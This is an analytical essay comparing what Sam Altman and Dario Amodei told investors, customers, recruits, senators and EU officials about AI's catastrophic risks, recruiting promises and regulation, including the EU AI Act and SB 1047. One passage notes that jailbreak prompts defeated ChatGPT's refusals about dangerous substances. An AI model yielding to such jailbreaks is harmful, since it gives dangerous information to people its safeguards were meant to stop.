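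Altman played down OpenAI's products to the audience. He called ChatGPT "very weak and imperfect" and said people were "begging to be disappointed" by the unreleased GPT-4. He also said OpenAI would release its technology more slowly than people wanted. When the interviewer asked whether competition might turn AI into a commodity, he said he hoped so, to some degree. He replied "We'll be fine" when she pointed out that this wasn't great for business.

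He could say this partly because OpenAI's structure at the time capped investors' profits. He said the cap meant that OpenAI had no incentive to "capture all of the infinite dollars". Some years earlier, he had told the same interviewer that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return. The audience laughed, but he said he meant it. He did make one claim about abundance that a venture capitalist could act on. He expected the next few years to create more new value than anything since Apple opened its App Store for the iPhone.

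Altman told the investors about both the risk of extinction and a rush to profit from AI in the same interview. This evidence is limited because he was not selling shares that evening and probably risked little by answering frankly, but it counts against the claim that he described the worst case only to legislators.

### Altman and the customers

That September, Altman spoke with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual customer conference. Salesforce's *The Future of Trusted AI with Marc Benioff and Sam Altman* is the transcript. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI chief* (2023) reported on the conversation on 13 September.

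Altman talked mostly about what businesses could do with AI. He promised models that would be dramatically more capable, reliable and easy to customise. He said one person with a good idea could do work that had previously taken a large team. He hoped that every student in the world could have a tutor, and that AI would help cure many diseases. He also said that companies could trust OpenAI with their data, and that the good from AI would be "orders of magnitude more than the bad".

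Benioff asked Altman to name the scariest thing he had seen in the lab. "Honestly, nothing super scary yet," Altman said. He added that something scary would come, and that OpenAI would not be surprised by it. His answer was about the models of 2023, so it doesn't conflict with his January remark about the worst possible future.

Altman repeated his view that alignment and capability are the same work, more firmly than he had in January. Asked how he balanced them, he called the usual framing of the question "nonsensical". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. OpenAI regarded this as a breakthrough in alignment, and it also turned a barely usable model into one people wanted to use.

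The example is good, but it concerns a system whose answers people can judge. It doesn't show that the same method will work on a system that knows much more than the people judging it. This hardly matters to a customer choosing software, but it matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. Altman himself had said in January that AGI would need a new set of safety standards.

The subject of catastrophe came up when Benioff asked about one of Altman's hobbies, preparing for emergencies. Altman said the hobby was left over from boyhood and wouldn't protect him or anyone else "if AI goes wrong". Benioff joked that Altman could escape to an Indonesian island, since Indonesia had given him a special visa. Altman replied that the AI could get there much faster.

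It was a joke, but it makes little sense unless AI could become dangerous to everyone on Earth. Salesforce left the exchange out of *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the shorter, edited version on its website. That version kept the line about nothing being very scary yet, but also Altman's worry that powerful AI would lead to more surveillance. A customer who read the article instead of watching the video missed the closest Altman came to a warning about catastrophe.

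According to Salesforce, the conversation took place the day before Altman spoke to American lawmakers. He told Benioff that he wanted a new agency, and that it would be great to start even if it was "just focused on insight and not oversight". In May he had asked the Senate for an agency that could take away the licences of companies like his, but an executive listening at Dreamforce would not have guessed that. He may have thought of the weaker agency as a first step towards the stronger one.

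OpenAI held its first conference for software developers on 6 November. Platformer's reporter, who was there, describes a packed hall and practical announcements. GPT-4 would be able to analyse about 300 pages at once, OpenAI would protect developers from copyright suits, and customers could build their own versions of ChatGPT without writing code. Altman avoided grand promises until the last few minutes, when he said "we will all have superpowers on demand".

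According to *Generative AI as Development Platform*, Altman said the best way to deal with safety is "gradual iterative deployment", which means releasing systems a little at a time so that society can adjust. This position suits OpenAI's commercial interest in launching products, but he had told venture capitalists the same thing in January, when he said that releasing weak systems early was better than releasing a very powerful one all at once.

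Platformer reports nothing from the keynote about catastrophe. The reporter himself raises the danger that agents might manipulate the stock market or write personalised scams. Altman gave a useful answer about the product, but he gave it to this one journalist after the keynote. Asked which actions GPT-4 should be able to take on the internet, he said that OpenAI was comfortable with clear, direct actions but not with high-level planning.

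### Comparing Altman's answers

Both investors and senators asked Altman some version of how badly AI could go wrong, so his answers offer the best matched comparison. In January, a member of the StrictlyVC audience asked for the worst case, and he answered "lights out for all of us". In May, Senator Blumenthal asked for his biggest nightmare, and Altman went no further than "significant harm to the world".

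The two questions are nearly the same and were asked four months apart. Altman had not changed his mind in between, since he signed the statement on extinction two weeks after the hearing. The most likely explanation for his different answers is the audience or the setting. A Senate hearing is more intimidating than an evening with venture capitalists, and speaking under oath may make anyone more careful.

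Altman's January answer doesn't contradict the one he gave the Senate in May, but it makes the May answer look worse. Blumenthal had offered a mild reading of an eight-year-old line, and Altman let it pass. He had repeated the view behind that line in different words that winter, so a change of mind probably doesn't explain his answer. The legislators heard the milder version, which looks like a misleading omission, at least for senators who had not read the January coverage or talked to him in private.

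The comparison between investors and customers is harder, because nobody at Dreamforce asked Altman for the worst case. The closest match is his claim that the good would be "orders of magnitude more than the bad", which means at least a hundred times more. If he was weighing a very good future against a disaster of equal size, the claim would hold only if the chance of disaster were about 1% or less. If the chance were 10%, the good future would have to be about 11 times as good as the disaster was bad for the claim to hold.

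Altman gave neither audience a probability. He may have thought the chance of disaster was tiny, or that a future with probes across the universe would be worth far more than 11 times the present world. Or he may have been counting only ordinary harms such as fraud, not extinction. In any of these cases, he could have said both things sincerely.

This is best classed as a difference of emphasis, because Altman was vague but didn't tell customers they were safe. At Dreamforce, a software conference, he told them that frightening results would come and that no amount of survival training would help if AI went wrong.

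### Amodei's odds

Amodei warned a business audience about loss of control before he warned the Senate. At a Fortune technology conference on 10 July 2023, he said AI could become too independent for people to control (Oreskovic, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, 2023). He divided the risks into short, medium and long term, as he did for senators 15 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that he left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. His warning was compatible with that sales pitch, because customers who fear AI have a reason to buy it from the company that sounds most worried.

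At TechCrunch's start-up conference in September, someone asked him about the limits of AI. "I'm not so sure there are any," he said, according to Fortune (2023). That could sound like a promise of endless growth to an investor, but it might have alarmed anyone who had heard his testimony in July.

His most quoted number comes from The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), released on 6 October. Amodei said that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be 10% to 25%. Bartlett, the host, invests in software companies for Redpoint Ventures, a venture-capital firm that manages $6 billion. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023), a podcast from a newsletter about venture capital, repeated the figure 11 days later and added drily, "That's comforting."

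NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) misreported the number as a one-in-four chance that AI would destroy humans. It used the top of the range and replaced a civilisation-scale catastrophe with extinction. Such a catastrophe could leave most people alive, and it could come from people misusing AI as well as from a system that escapes control.

In July, Amodei told senators that existential risk was "at least potentially real". Ten weeks later, he gave an investor a figure as high as 25%. If both statements were about human extinction, the first would be a serious understatement.

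But the October figure covers more than extinction or a permanent loss of control. If most of it came from misuse, such as the biological attacks he had described to the senators in detail, the chance of those two outcomes might be a few per cent, and "at least potentially real" would be coy rather than false. He had also told the subcommittee that he was setting the long-term risks aside. The difference is one of emphasis, since he told the senators about one danger and when to expect it, and gave the investor a rough overall figure for all the dangers.

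The total would still have been useful to the senators. A legislator deciding how much time to give AI relative to Congress's other work could learn more from "10 to 25 percent" than from a remark about science fiction.

Bartlett's podcast was also a fairly safe place for Amodei to be frank about the danger. Amazon had announced a large investment in Anthropic less than two weeks earlier, which he and Bartlett discussed in the episode, so he was not risking that deal. An estimate in the April deck would be much stronger evidence that he told investors about the danger when he needed their money.

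Amodei has since given a Washington audience a number too. At an Axios event in September 2025, the interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. He said he really hated the term, but put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios defined the term as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which is narrower than "really, really badly".

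## What did they tell safety-minded researchers and recruits?

To recruit researchers who feared AI, OpenAI promised in 2015 to build it more carefully than Google would, and Anthropic promised in 2021 to build it more carefully than OpenAI would. Former colleagues have since accused Altman, in one case under oath, of telling different people opposite things, though most of the known examples concern how he ran the company rather than what he said about AI's dangers. Critics say Anthropic's leaders privately promised not to push the capabilities frontier. That allegation is more relevant to AI's risks, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

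Companies make promises to recruits about how they will behave, which they mostly don't do with senators and investors. A broken promise differs from the contradictions discussed so far because the company may break it years after making it. The company may have meant the promise and then changed its mind, or found it too expensive to keep. The promise was dishonest when it was made only if the speaker never intended to keep it or already doubted that he could. That is hard to prove later, but a researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of the promise has lost something even if the speaker was sincere.

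### Altman's pitch in 2015

In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk out of the blue to propose a Manhattan Project for AI. Andrew Marantz described the email in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview about his and Ronan Farrow's New Yorker investigation of Altman. Marantz said the comparison let Altman cast OpenAI as the good guys and sometimes China, sometimes Google, as the bad guys.

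According to Farrow, Altman told Musk that AI could destroy humanity, and that they should set up an organisation that put safety first and was willing to slow down. The people most capable of building advanced AI were also among the most frightened of it, and many of Farrow's sources said Altman had assured recruits he was as scared as they were. OpenAI was then a nonprofit and might not match Google's pay, but it could offer recruits a good cause. Ilya Sutskever, who became its chief scientist, turned down $6 million a year at Google to join.

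Altman expressed this fear openly, and recruits heard roughly the same thing in private. That same year, he published the line about superhuman machine intelligence that Blumenthal later read back to him in the Senate.

Farrow found a hint that Altman tailored his views to the people he wanted to recruit. People who knew Altman's thinking at the time said he had been very optimistic about technology in general, then saw many leaders in the field, including Musk, becoming apocalyptic. He may have adopted their fear because it would help him recruit them. But he may also have become sincerely worried by listening to them, since most people who sincerely worry about AI come to do so by listening to worried experts.

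In January 2023, Altman told venture capitalists much the same thing that OpenAI's recruits had heard in 2015. He gave his "lights out" answer and said that OpenAI would be slow to release its technology.

### Did he change his mind?

The message changed after that. Marantz said that Altman's blog posts from two or three years earlier had warned of a rogue AI that could wipe out humanity, while his recent ones promised cures for cancer. Altman had also begun to illustrate the alignment problem with Instagram's algorithms, which tempt people to waste their time. Marantz said Altman had either been lying before or was lying now.

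David Remnick, who was interviewing the reporters, suggested another possibility, that AI research had made Altman less alarmed. Marantz replied that Altman could have said so but had redefined the problem instead.

Marantz has a point that someone who changes his mind about whether AI could end the world might be expected to say so. But people's views often change gradually, without their noticing. Marantz also overstated the change in Altman's position when he summed it up as not needing to worry about "all that doomers stuff". Days after the investigation came out, Altman wrote that the "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that the industry had to get safety right, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. In September 2026 he gave unfinished safety work as a reason for keeping OpenAI private.

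Researchers, investors and legislators can all read the same blog posts, so a change in the posts looks like a change over time rather than a different story for each audience. People who joined because of the old story have the strongest complaint. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and the original nonprofit holds only a minority stake. Musk alleges in his lawsuit that OpenAI's leaders shifted to making money without his knowledge, Fortune (2026) reported from the trial. Farrow said critics think Altman could have been more open about the profit motive, and perhaps earlier.

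If Altman already expected in 2015 to turn OpenAI into a profit-making company, then he misled Sutskever and others by omission, because the nonprofit was part of what he offered them in place of Google's money. If he came to want this only later, he broke a promise that he had meant. Farrow, who spent a year on the story, thinks that Altman often believes what he says when he says it, which makes the second explanation more likely.

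### Selling AGI to governments

Some OpenAI recruits took seriously the idea that they had joined the good guys. Farrow said that the company's leaders once entertained a plan to sell AGI to the highest international bidder and play the United States, China and Russia off against one another. Some employees threatened to quit, and one told the reporters that the idea was "insane". OpenAI did not go ahead with the plan, and says it was just one of many ideas it considered for a time. According to Marantz, another defence was that the leaders had talked about giving the technology to these countries, not selling it.

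Keach Hagey, who wrote a biography of Altman, has reported a similar dispute among OpenAI's early leaders over whether the company could one day sell AGI to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI from 2016 to 2020, found the idea completely unacceptable, but co-founder Greg Brockman, now the company's president, did not, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*.

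So the discussion very probably took place, although both accounts may draw on some of the same people. It is less clear whether it was a plan at the highest levels or an argument about a hypothetical, which would be less damning because companies do discuss ideas they would never carry out. The episode does show that some recruits thought "safety first" ruled out certain buyers while at least one co-founder didn't, and that nobody seems to have settled this when the recruits were hired. It doesn't show that Altman lied to them about safety.

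### The memos and the notes

The New Yorker published the investigation in April 2026. Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than 100 people with close connections to Altman, and to Altman himself many times. They also had documents that senior OpenAI staff wrote before the dispute became public. Tech Brew described these as secret memos that Sutskever compiled and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at the company.

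Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters describing this material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some OpenAI board members took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a role on which humanity's future might depend. The board fired him in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and he returned within days.

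The memos record many small incidents that troubled Sutskever when he put them together. Marantz said they contain no single piece of conclusive evidence. Farrow described a pattern in which Altman is able and inclined to tell different groups possibly conflicting things, so that each group feels he shares its concerns. Farrow thought most of the reporters' sources had found that they couldn't count on even basic truthfulness from Altman.

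Few of these incidents were about AI's risks, so they leave open whether Altman tailors his warnings about AI. In the most trivial, colleagues recalled Altman claiming to be a champion table-tennis player, then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman says he was probably joking. Some people alleged that he had concealed some of his financial interests. Microsoft executives complained that OpenAI had reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights to supply certain models and, on the same day, announced a deal with Amazon that they thought was incompatible with those rights. Both announcements were public, so Altman wasn't relying on either company being unaware of what OpenAI had announced with the other.

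In another incident, according to someone who was there, Altman called Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, into a room and accused them of working against him. He named another executive as his source. When they called that executive in, the executive denied having said it, and Altman then said he had never claimed the executive had. If this account is accurate, Altman contradicted himself within a single meeting. But it rests on one person's recollection, and the subject was office politics.

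Farrow only briefly mentioned the allegation that matters most for safety. Some people said that Altman had deceived board members and executives about what safety testing a product required. A false statement to directors about testing would have been more than a difference of emphasis, because it would have kept them from doing their job of overseeing him. Altman's defenders could fairly ask which product it was and exactly what he said.

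A more recent example comes closer to a matched comparison. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models to launch autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance. Altman said publicly that OpenAI stood with Anthropic and that these were the right limits. According to Marantz, Altman was privately negotiating with the Pentagon for the same contract, which OpenAI then won.

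The two positions are compatible if Altman was asking the Pentagon for the same limits. But an OpenAI researcher who heard that the company stood with Anthropic would be unlikely to guess that it was also trying to replace Anthropic. On Marantz's account, the omission was misleading. The evidence is fairly good because the statement was public and the deal followed within weeks, though the timing of the private talks is known only from the reporters' sources.

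### Testimony under oath

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 gave some of these accusations a firmer basis. On 6 May, lawyers played recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who briefly replaced Altman after the firing. She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said he had created chaos and had at times been deceptive with her and others.

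Murati's testimony is the best evidence for the general charge, because she was a named witness with first-hand knowledge who could be punished for lying. It also matches what she reportedly told staff in 2023, that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (Fortune, 2025, citing an article by the journalist Karen Hao). Sutskever said at the time that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button".

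Sutskever also confirmed some of the written record when Musk's lawyer questioned him on 1 October 2025. He agreed that he had put two screenshots in his memo, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

Many of the accusers also have a reason to think badly of Altman. Musk wanted the court to remove him. Sutskever and Amodei both left to found their own AI companies, and Amodei's dislike of Altman seems personal as well as commercial. Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies knowingly selling a harmful product, and he wrote to colleagues that the Pentagon deal fitted a pattern he had "seen often from Sam Altman". Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* traced the rift partly to arguments over power and credit.

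Amodei took his notes at OpenAI before Anthropic existed, so he can't have written them to help Anthropic compete. He could still have written them out of resentment. Farrow became wary of what rivals say about Altman after he received repeated calls about damaging claims on Altman's personal life, for which the reporters found no evidence. The Decoder also noted that after Altman's return, an internal investigation cleared him of charges that he had been manipulative and dishonest.

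Altman has probably told colleagues conflicting things more often than most executives do. Murati, Sutskever and Amodei reached similar conclusions, and the documents predate the lawsuit. But none of the three is quoted as saying that he told researchers one thing about extinction and investors another, and their conclusions don't imply that he did.

### Altman's explanation

Altman replied to the article in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, and called it "incendiary". He wrote that he was not proud of being conflict-averse, which had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI", or of how he had behaved in the dispute with the old board. He called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation" and apologised to the people he had hurt. In the passages TheWrap quoted, he explained his temperament and did not address the allegations one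 by one.

This is more contrite than what he seems to have told investors in November 2023. In Farrow's paraphrase, Altman won their support partly by saying that the board had fired him over something vaporous. (Farrow also thought the board had explained itself badly, which made it easy for him to say so.)

Farrow found the explanation plausible. A man who hates disappointing people will tend to tell each of them what they hope to hear, and to mean it while he is with them. That doesn't excuse saying false things, but it does suggest a different motive from the one critics usually assume. A schemer would frighten lawmakers because fear serves his company, whereas someone eager to please would follow each lawmaker's lead about what to fear.

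The Senate hearing of May 2023 fits the second description better. Blumenthal suggested that Altman's greatest fear might be unemployment, and Altman talked about unemployment. Researchers who feared AI in 2015 wanted a founder who shared their fear, and they got one. Altman's answer to venture capitalists in January 2023 is harder to explain this way, because they had asked for the best and worst cases, and few investors want to hear that the worst case includes their own deaths.

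### What Anthropic told its early staff

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and their reason for leaving became its appeal to recruits. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders did not think OpenAI's leaders took safety seriously enough or could be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some said Amodei and Altman had also fallen out personally. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers.

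OpenAI recruited Sutskever by presenting itself as an alternative to Google, and Anthropic later recruited people as an alternative to OpenAI. A promise to be more careful than a rival is easy to believe. It is also hard to break, because a company can become much more aggressive and still be the more careful of the two.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Ivan Vendrov, 2026) is a useful account of what a recruit heard in practice. Vendrov describes events between October 2022 and May 2023, when he held a junior role in an office of about forty people. He wrote very little down at the time and gives only the gist of conversations. He also warns that emotionally intense moments are over-represented and that his memories do not describe what Anthropic is like.

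Vendrov was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI when one of Anthropic's co-founders took him aside after lunch. Vendrov said the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder disagreed, saying that serious people in Washington were watching closely and that they trusted him. Vendrov now thinks this was when he decided to join Anthropic.

A recruiter then asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had. He wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer, and he said yes. After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote to the staff that this set the wrong tone, since they weren't there to get rich, and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Somebody at lunch assumed that everyone had joined because they were worried about existential risk. One of Vendrov's colleagues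 replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and there was an awkward pause.

Vendrov soon felt the job was not the one he had accepted. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would put its models to beneficial use, but others had already made most of those decisions. The company was pursuing dull applications, such as automating customer support, to earn revenue that would help it raise more money to pay for bigger models and more research.

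This disappointment is common in new jobs and doesn't amount to deception about AI. Vendrov's account is valuable because it shows that he understood by November 2022, several months before TechCrunch obtained the fundraising deck, that Anthropic meant to sell products and train larger models. Staff and investors therefore heard the same plan, but staff heard that money and models were a means to do safety research, while investors heard that the companies with the best models would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

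These messages differ in emphasis, since each audience heard what it cared about. They would have been misleading if Anthropic's leaders had hidden the scale of their commercial ambition from people who joined to work on safety, but Vendrov, who was junior and unhappy, seems to have had little trouble discovering it.

### The promise about the frontier

Some critics accuse Anthropic of a more specific deception. They claim its leaders told early backers and staff that the company would not push the capabilities frontier. If they did, the deck seems to conflict with that assurance, because it pitched investors on a model ten times as powerful as any that existed.

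The claim is weak evidence because it is about private conversations, and small differences in wording would change its meaning. "We won't push the frontier" could mean that Anthropic would stay well behind the best models, or that it might draw level with the leader but would not overtake it. A founder could also have been describing his intention at the time, which a listener who wanted reassurance remembered as a promise.

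The deck contradicts the first meaning but can be reconciled with the second. Anthropic expected to need 18 months to build a model ten times as powerful as those of April 2023, and its rivals would be improving their own models in that time. The growth rates Amodei gave the Senate that July imply that the resources going into leading systems would multiply by between 13 and 90 in 18 months. Resources aren't the same as power, and the deck's tenfold figure may refer to something else. But if growth in resources and growth in power are even roughly comparable, Anthropic's model might only keep up with its rivals' models.

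The sentence about nobody catching up can also be read as allowing for more than one leader, because it referred to the companies, in the plural, that would train the best models of 2025 and 2026. Anthropic could be one of them, far ahead of any newcomer but level with OpenAI or slightly behind it.

Amodei said something close to this in public when he argued in his Senate testimony that a company at the frontier was well placed to develop protections against powerful AI. Anyone who believed in 2022 that Anthropic would stay far behind had reason to doubt it by the summer of 2023. His argument leaves open whether a company at the frontier may also advance it.

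The second meaning gives a worried researcher much less than it appears to. A company in the lead has to hurry when a competitor is close behind. Anthropic could therefore keep a promise never to release the world's most powerful model and still make OpenAI release its own models sooner, even though the promise was supposed to limit the speed of the race. If a founder knew that a recruit took his words to mean Anthropic would stay well behind, and didn't correct the recruit, that omission was misleading even if every word was true.

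Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, has published a long list of commitments that he says the company made and then broke. He addressed it largely to Anthropic employees and people thinking of joining, and asked them to consider whether the company and its leaders were what they claimed to be.

Other researchers objected that the collection seemed one-sided. They said that leaders sometimes have to change their minds, and that a broken commitment doesn't by itself show whether a leader meant to deceive. They also thought "untrustworthy" was too broad a charge, and that critics should say which standard Anthropic had failed to meet and whether OpenAI, or companies in general, do any better.

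Samin answered that a blunt verdict on a complicated organisation can still be true. One of his defenders gave what seems to be a better reply, arguing that a recruit who wants to know whether Anthropic will keep its next commitment doesn't need to know why it broke the last one. If the company drops promises whenever they become hard to keep, its sincerity won't help him. That argument is right about whether to rely on the company, but it doesn't show that anyone lied, which would require evidence of what the speaker intended.

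It is fairest, then, to call the frontier promise itself unproven. A dated email or a recording from 2021 or 2022 would change that, as would accounts from several named people who each heard the same words and had not discussed them with each other.

### The break in 2026

By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, part of the community that had supplied its early staff had turned against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." He said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

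Adler is a reliable source on his own opinion, but his second remark is about unnamed acquaintances and can't show how many researchers agree. Five people who spoke to Nolan, three of them former employees, said that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It now has more than 5,000 employees.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, was more guarded when he left. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. He said he had seen this in himself, in society and in the organisation, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The Decoder reasonably took this to mean that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, but Sharma was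 describing a company that found its promises hard to keep. He didn't say that its leaders had made them in bad faith.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a business can build AI carefully and still succeed, and by getting companies to compete on safety. "We remain true to our vision", the spokesperson said. A recruit from 2021 might accept that the vision is the same and still object that it involves racing other companies.

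Much of the quarrel is about how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, which he still thinks inadequate. He writes that the company looks great to people who think its methods can solve the problem, but that if the problem goes well beyond those methods, the outlook is grim for everyone. Two researchers who heard the same pitch from the same founder in 2021 could disagree today about whether he kept his word, because one has since concluded that careful building isn't enough.

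The share offering also makes it harder to compare what Anthropic tells its researchers with what it tells its investors, because an employee who owns shares now belongs to both audiences. Vendrov's recruiter had wanted him to give away most of his shares.

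## Did they ask for the same rules in private as in public?

In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that could license AI companies. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had privately asked European officials to loosen the rules they were drafting for its products. In 2024 it opposed a California safety bill that Anthropic cautiously favoured after winning several changes. In 2025 Altman said that a heavy-handed system of government approval would be disastrous. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can want regulation and still oppose a particular law. But OpenAI was usually more specific about which rules it opposed than about which it wanted.

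Much of this lobbying was not very private. The letters about the California bill went to elected officials, and the senders must have expected other people to read them. The European documents are better evidence of what OpenAI asked for when it didn't expect outsiders to see its requests.

### OpenAI's paper for Brussels

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems largely by what people use them for. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, must meet strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. In 2022, European legislators were deciding how the Act should treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which customers could use for risky or harmless purposes.

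That June, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels. The employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo (2023), "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like." Perrigo's Time article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, is based on documents he obtained through freedom of information requests.

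OpenAI gave a fuller answer in a seven-page white paper in September. It argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. The draft law exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to think someone might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this condition would encourage companies to "turn a blind eye to potential risks". It proposed exempting any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

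This is a good argument, since a safety law shouldn't punish a company for studying how its product could go wrong. It was also convenient for OpenAI, which said it already took many such measures, so its proposed wording would have exempted the company from the high-risk duties with little extra work.

The company made three other main requests:

- Drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it produced text that people could mistake for a human's. OpenAI preferred to rely on the Act's disclosure rules, which could require measures such as watermarks.
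- Let providers make safety updates without a new formal assessment, as long as they did not expect the update to harm anyone. If it did turn out to be harmful, they would have to undo it.
- Limit the high-risk categories in hiring and education to systems that materially affect someone's opportunities. Software that rejected applicants would still be high-risk, but software that drafted job descriptions or exam questions would not.

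OpenAI also told the officials that AGI could "profoundly benefit society". It discussed deepfakes, disinformation and hate speech, but not catastrophic risk. The draft law dealt mainly with ordinary uses of AI, so the omission was probably a difference of emphasis. But these officials were writing the world's most comprehensive AI law, and OpenAI gave them no indication in the paper that its chief executive thought AI might end humanity.

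The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment on human-like text, or earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. It gave a shorter list of duties to providers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large quantities of data. They would have to carry out risk assessments, prevent illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, after reviewing the white paper for Perrigo.

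OpenAI may not have been the reason, since Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to move the strictest duties onto companies that put AI to high-risk uses. Parliament's text then went through another round of negotiations. The finished law has separate provisions for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025, according to OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024, later updated).

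OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that the draft had changed a great deal since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted about its safety work, but refused when anyone proposed making that work the legal minimum. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI had offered to write some of its practices into the law, though it did so to avoid stricter duties.

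The white paper is compatible with what Altman told the Senate, because he wanted licences for systems approaching AGI and GPT-3 was nowhere near that. To show that OpenAI told Europe and America different things, a critic would need to know what it asked European officials in the spring of 2023 to do about GPT-4 and its successors.

A meeting on 31 March, six weeks before the Senate hearing, provides a small piece of evidence. OpenAI showed Commission officials ChatGPT's safety features and told them the model could be made to refuse requests for information about making dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that researchers had got round such refusals with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. His extracts from the record don't show whether OpenAI mentioned this or whether the officials already knew it. If neither was the case, the officials left with too much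 confidence in the safeguards.

### Altman's threat to leave Europe

On 24 May 2023, eight days after testifying to the Senate, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). He said the company would try to comply with the AI Act, but "if we can't comply we will cease operating" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He thought the current draft was over-regulation, though he had heard that legislators would pull it back. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that there was no point in "attempting blackmail". By Friday, Altman was saying he was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*).

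This reversal is smaller than it looks, because he had threatened to leave only if the company found that it couldn't obey the law. That threat is consistent with having no plans to leave.

Comparing Altman's statements in London and Washington is more useful, because he made them eight days apart and is unlikely to have changed his mind about regulation in that time. He had asked senators for rules on future systems, but the European draft would also have covered products he was already selling. So he could sincerely have wanted the rules he asked senators for and still disliked the European draft.

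It is unclear which clauses he thought OpenAI might be unable to obey. If they imposed duties meant for hiring software, he was consistent, but if they required safety assessments of powerful models, he was threatening to leave Europe over something close to what he had just recommended to the Senate.

### Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing catastrophes. The bill's definition of a catastrophe included mass casualties and damage of more than $500 million.

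Anthropic first wrote about the bill on 23 July, to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if legislators made all of its proposed changes. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported Wiener as saying that the amendments made in August took Anthropic's concerns into account. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to assess the new version. In that letter, Anthropic (2024) described it as about halfway between the original bill and the one the company had asked for. The two letters show the main changes:

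| Subject | Bill in July 2024 | What Anthropic wanted | Bill in late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before any harm | The state could seek large penalties if a safety plan fell short of its standards | Action only over a missing or ignored plan, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophe | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
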